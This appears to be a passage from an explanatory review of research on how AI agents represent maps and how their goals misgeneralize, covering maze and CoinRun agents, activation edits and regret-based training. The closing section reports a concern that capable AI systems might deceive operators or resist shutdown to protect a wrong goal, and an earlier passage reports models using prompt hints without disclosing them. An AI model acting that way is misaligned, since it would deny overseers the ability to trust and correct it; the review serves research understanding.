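The model recovered better at junctions where training routes often turned. The taxi models trained on shortest paths also failed after a few detours, but Xia and colleagues' model had an accurate map of where places were. Its estimate of its own position may have been too coarse, though. During a route, a probe could read the model's position only to within about 3 kilometers, in a city where the next parallel road is 1 kilometer away. On familiar routes, the road names would be enough to keep it on course.

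### Writing the map down

Written reasoning lets a model store intermediate results and reread them. In 2023, telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on shortcuts through a new door from 0.56 to 1.00, but made no difference for shortcuts through a portal.

Writing out a map before choosing a path seems to help language models plan. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) reports that models trained to do this could handle larger grids than those in their training, while models trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning could not. Examples in the prompt alone did not get the language models of that time to produce useful maps.

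Lepori and colleagues also gave their hidden layouts to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some had moderate success when the words lay along a line, but they nearly always failed on grids. When the prompt stated the coordinates, both Gemini models got almost everything right. They could also usually recognize that a list came from a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid. Their main difficulty was apparently working out which word belonged on which square.

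A model may write out a map without using it to choose a route. One way to test this is to remove the written reasoning altogether. When Lepori and colleagues did this, Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes got better. A more specific test would be to stop the model after it has written its map, delete one connection, and let it continue. If it computes its route from the written map, it should avoid that connection. Researchers would also have to remove the original description, or the model could use it to restore the connection. Such tests are needed because language models do not reliably report what influenced them. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which models used hints planted in their prompts but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

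### Maps and simulators outside the model

In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had to explore a map before answering questions about it. They converted small areas of 15 real cities into grids of 20 by 20 squares with roads, junctions and places of interest. The agent saw only its immediate surroundings at each step. After exploring, it answered questions about directions and distances and planned routes between places. The researchers varied how the agent explored, how it recorded what it saw, and how they prompted it to reason.

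How an agent explored had little effect on its final accuracy, but agents planned routes substantially better when their memory preserved either the order of the journey or the network of connections. An ordered record is a remembered route, but an agent that notices where the journey crosses itself can combine its pieces into a new route, as Fang and Rajan's transformer did, so whether a record serves as a route or a map depends on how the agent uses it.

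In December 2025, Wei and colleagues also found that newer and larger models stopped improving on these tasks beyond a certain level, and they argue that better spatial memory will help more than scale. This may not hold for later models.

A simulator does more than a map because it works out the consequences of a move for the agent. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) offered a simulator to nine models that take both images and text. The tasks included Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving through 3D rooms and handling objects with a robot arm. In these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try a move and see the result before deciding whether to make it. This should greatly help an agent that plans.

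Most of the models rarely simulated moves, and on average all but the GPT-5 models did worse when they had the option. Larger GPT models simulated less than smaller ones. Llama models simulated most, with little benefit. Qian and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor decisions about when to simulate, how to interpret the results and how to act on them. But in their published procedure, a simulated move uses up one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real move does. Simulating therefore left fewer turns for real moves, which could account for some of the lower scores and would make it sensible to simulate sparingly.

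An external map is the easiest kind to test because researchers don't have to interpret activations. A log shows whether the agent opened the map file or ran the simulator, and if it did neither, its route came from somewhere else. If the agent did open the file, researchers can close a road in the file while leaving it open in the environment. An agent that computes its route from the file will detour around that road, while one that repeats a remembered route will still take it.

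## What happens to an agent's goals when its surroundings change?

Closing a road in an agent's map file tests how the agent finds its way but not where it is trying to go, and an agent can navigate very well toward the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem, which they call goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from capability failure, in which an agent no longer does anything sensible outside its training distribution.

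### Four agents with the same training score

Whether an agent has a map is a separate question from whether it pursues the goal its designer intended. Suppose a designer wants an agent to fetch cheese and trains it in a single maze where the cheese is always in the top right corner. At least four kinds of agent could earn a perfect score. The first uses a map to reach the cheese. The second uses an equally good map to reach the corner. The third steps toward the cheese whenever the cheese is visible, which happens to work in this maze. The fourth repeats a stored series of turns.

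The last two agents are response learners. They don't represent where their movements lead, so their "goal" can only mean, loosely, the cue that triggers those movements. For the third agent this cue is the cheese, as the designer intended, and for the fourth it is just the previous step in the series.

| Agent | Start moves | Walls move | Cheese moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, heads for the cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese |
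| Map, heads for the corner | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Goes to the empty corner |
| Steps toward visible cheese | Gets stuck if a wall is in the way | Gets stuck if a wall is in the way | Gets stuck if a wall is in the way |
| Repeats its turns | Ends up in the wrong place | Walks into a wall | Goes to the empty corner |

The response learners mostly fail visibly, but the corner-seeking agent gets the cheese in both of the first two columns. A designer who tested only new starts and new walls would therefore think it had learned the right goal. When only the cheese moves, the corner-seeker ends up in the same place as the agent that repeats its turns, so this test can't distinguish a wrong goal from a stored route, just as moving the bottle couldn't for robot arms. To tell them apart, a tester has to move both the cheese and the start. The corner-seeker then still reaches the corner,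 but the agent that repeats its turns doesn't.

Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent took. If the agent was pursuing some goal, the probability of the path is

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

where η(R) is the probability of goal R before seeing the path. The second explanation uses the same sum over fixed rules instead of goals. In their test, each rule chose a move based on what was directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square, so it described a response learner. By their definition, an agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward but the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second.

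The definition was tested on paths across a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Paths to the goal's old location and paths to its new one were both rated goal-directed with 99.99% probability. Paths that wandered until they met a memorized route, then followed it, were rated at only 7%. A program generated all these paths to fit the descriptions, so the test checks the definition but provides little evidence about trained networks. The calculations also become impractical in large environments.

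### Agents that solve the maze and miss the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a network in 100,000 randomly generated mazes, always with the cheese in the top right corner. Its input was a picture of the maze, and it had no memory of earlier steps. Because the mazes had different walls, no fixed series of turns could reach the cheese in all of them. When the researchers put the cheese in random places in new mazes, the agent still went to the top right corner instead of the cheese.

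As in the dual-solution task for rats, training had rewarded two solutions equally, and only the test distinguished them. The maze agent behaved like a place learner, which was a mistake in this case. Through place learning, an agent can learn how to reach a location, but not whether reaching it was the intended goal.

The researchers trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a square region in the corner, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions found randomly placed cheese more often, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

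A wrong goal need not be a place. In another version, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in its way. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. The agent could not have learned from its training whether color or shape mattered.

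In the keys-and-chests task, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the ratio was reversed in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Collecting keys had been a good way to earn reward in training because keys were scarce, and the agent kept doing it when it no longer helped.

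### A wrong goal without a map

In CoinRun, the running and jumping game, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end of the level in training. When they moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) got the same result with coins at the end, but found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them everywhere.

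The agent could have been trying to reach the end wall or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it walked through and kept moving right.

This agent combined a critic, which estimates values, with an actor, which chooses moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In the test with the passable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going. The two components had learned different wrong goals, so describing the agent as having a single goal is too simple.

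"Keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way" sounds more like a habit than a use of a map. No one has shown that the CoinRun agent knows how its level is laid out, and it wouldn't need to know this to behave as it does. The four cases are therefore too neat, because a response learner can also pursue the wrong thing competently if its response works almost everywhere.

Agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level still missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent blind to coins would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up that puts this advantage at 3.63% for a standard agent, suggests that the agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, rather than partly seeking coins. It also reports that another agent learned the right goal by continuing to train in the test levels without any reward.

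### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They tested it in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. It reached the cheese in 71% of them, so it clearly did not just head for the corner.

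Three distances predicted the agent's choice at the fork with 82% accuracy. The agent was more likely to get the cheese when the cheese was closer to the corner, fewer steps from the fork, or closer to the fork in a straight line. The number of steps depends on the walls, so the network apparently takes the layout into account. An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would have no reason to use the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

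The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers inspected them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was: channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They then replaced the activity of these channels with activity from a different maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in that different maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they carry other information too.

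The effect was small when averaged over every square of the maze, probably in part because the agent has only one sensible way to go at most squares. Activity from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed move probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one number in channel 55, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, to 5.5. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, made the edit for each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probability of a correct step on the way there. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are probabilities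 per step, so an agent with a 0.647 chance of a correct step would walk straight to a target ten steps away only about 1% of the time.

The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's location.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, and used the difference as a "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the corner, from a maze with and without an open path to the extreme top right. Adding it drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not deter the agent. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

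These results show that the location of one target is partly separable from the ability to get there, since the agent could still find its way through the maze when researchers changed the target without retraining it. The results are much weaker evidence for a separate representation of what the agent wants. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that the subtraction changed what the network detected, not how much the network valued cheese. The pull toward the corner also remained after the edits to the cheese channels. The goal compass in the taxi model is a clearer example of a target that researchers can change, but that model receives its destination as an input.

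### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Adding a few unusual levels to training may not prevent goal misgeneralization, even though placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, the agent may still have the goal of reaching the corner.

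Their remedy uses regret, the reward an agent misses in a level:

regret = best possible reward − the agent's reward

An agent that seeks the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and nearly the highest possible regret when it is elsewhere. In minimax-regret training, an adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, which are in effect probe trials, and the agent trains on them.

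Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the lowest possible, the agent's average reward will be within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, though they also give a modified version for agents that can't. The proof also requires a reward that is correct in the unusual levels and a designer who can train the agent there.

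One study compared ordinary and regret-based training on three small grid-world tasks, varying the share of levels in which the intended and unintended goals required different behavior. In the first task, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Under ordinary training, agents learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. Under all the regret-based methods, they learned to seek the cheese when it was elsewhere in 1% of levels, and some methods worked with an even smaller share. Ordinary training also needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the two goals in a keys-and-chests task, but only 1% in a task where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the agent could learn to seek the dish instead.

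The regret-based methods differed in how the adversary found levels. One kind could only store and replay levels that had come up by chance, so it failed when levels that distinguished the goals were too rare. Another could also edit levels. When it received the exact regret for each level, it worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When no such levels came up by chance, it could still succeed, but only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

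In practice, no one knows the best possible reward in a complicated level, so the more realistic methods estimated it from the highest reward the agent had achieved there. In levels with 10 keys and only 3 chests, an agent rarely scores well by luck, so this estimate is too low and the level seems to offer little more to gain. The adversary therefore can't reliably find the levels that would correct the agent, and with this estimate the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

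### Goals left over from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it will pursue when training leaves several open. They trained 298 agents in small random mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object, and some trained with a distractor object that earned no reward. Afterward the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, in 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

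Training didn't require agents to have consistent preferences between these objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the right color to the right shape, so shape does not matter more in every network. The two studies used different networks and objects.

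Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. Brown and Young modeled this by giving each color and shape a value and adding the two to get an object's value. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. A simplified version shows what follows. Suppose the target is 1.4, all values start at zero, and both features learn at the same rate:

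1. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.7 each.
2. A black cross now has a value of 0.7. Training on it adds another 0.7, which brings cross to 1.05 and black to 0.35.
3. A red diamond is now worth 0.7 and a black diamond 0.35.

The agent was last trained with a black cross, but it prefers red diamonds to black ones. The cross shape was already valuable, so the color black had less value left to gain. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking", and Brown and Young drew partly on models of animal conditioning.

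In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model has 57 parameters, which all the agents share, and it predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3%. A version that used both stages but not their order was right in 87.1%, so the order made little difference overall. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages reasonably well.

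This is better evidence than a few striking failures, because it shows that wrong goals can be predictable. But Brown and Young used one network design in one kind of maze and trained each agent only once. Their objects had just two obvious features, and a designer of a more complicated system might not know which features to include in such a model.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

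Minimax-regret training assumes one right goal. Other agents have to pursue whatever goal they are given as input, such as an instruction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that does this well enough must contain a predictive model of its environment, even if a model-free algorithm trained it.

The theorem applies to a fully observable environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always chooses the same action in the same situation. For every goal with up to n parts, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The goals can involve reaching states in a certain order, or a choice between two such sequences.

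In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it, and the agent has to push it 50 times. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button first and the door then opens at most k times, or if it presses a blue button first and the door then opens more than k times. A competent agent presses the button with the better odds, which is blue for small k and red for large k. The switch comes at about k = 35, which is 70% of 50. An observer who sees only which button the agent presses for each k can therefore estimate how often the door opens.

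Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate of the whole set of transition probabilities. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value. Agents that can achieve longer goals, or fail less often, must contain more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no model, since its optimal choices don't reveal the probabilities.

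In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the procedure recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. It also shows that the theorem holds for agents that are competent at fewer kinds of goal.

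Richens and colleagues are clear that their theorem proves a model exists in the agent's behavior, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table with the best action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could infer the transition probabilities from the table. By the definition used for rats, the table wouldn't be a cognitive map, since the agent would not use a representation of the connections to choose its actions.

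The theorem also doesn't establish what an agent will pursue when the designer's instruction is ambiguous, or when training has taught the agent to misread it. The procedure assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goal it receives. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent doesn't receive a goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even a nearly perfect world model in a general agent could be equally useful for fetching the cheese and for going to the corner.

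### Are maps dangerous and habits safe?

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. This gives some reason to think that agents with maps are more dangerous than response learners. The corner-seeking agent passes more tests than a response learner does, but it is also better at reaching places it shouldn't go.

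Habits can easily cause serious accidents. A robot arm that reaches for where the bottle used to be will do so whatever is there now, which in a kitchen could be someone's hand. The failure is visible, but possibly too late to prevent harm. Habits also persist when the reason for them has gone, as when rats kept making their usual turn after eating their fill of the reward. The CoinRun agent may be following little more than a habit of moving right, yet it gets past obstacles competently while missing the coin.

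Maps also have an advantage once someone notices the mistake. A designer who wants a model-based agent to go somewhere else only has to change the goal, because the agent can use the same model to plan for the new one. Richens and colleagues make the general point that an accurate world model is enough to find a good policy for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. A response learner has to learn new movements, as the Q-learner did when the food moved in the two-corridor maze.

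The experiments only partly support this argument. Banino and colleagues' agent went straight to a new place when its stored goal was replaced, but their software kept the goal in a separate input. The maze network had no such input, and the edits only sometimes worked and did not remove the attraction to the corner. Retraining may not remove an old goal either, since Brown and Young's agents kept some preferences from their first stage of training.

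Langosco and colleagues also worry that much more capable systems might deceive their operators or prevent them from shutting the system down to protect a wrong goal. Such a system would need to represent its operators and predict their actions. None of the maze agents could do that, so they did not resist edits to their activity. If an agent's world model did include the people trying to correct it, the agent could use the knowledge that makes a new goal easy to pursue to protect its old goal instead.
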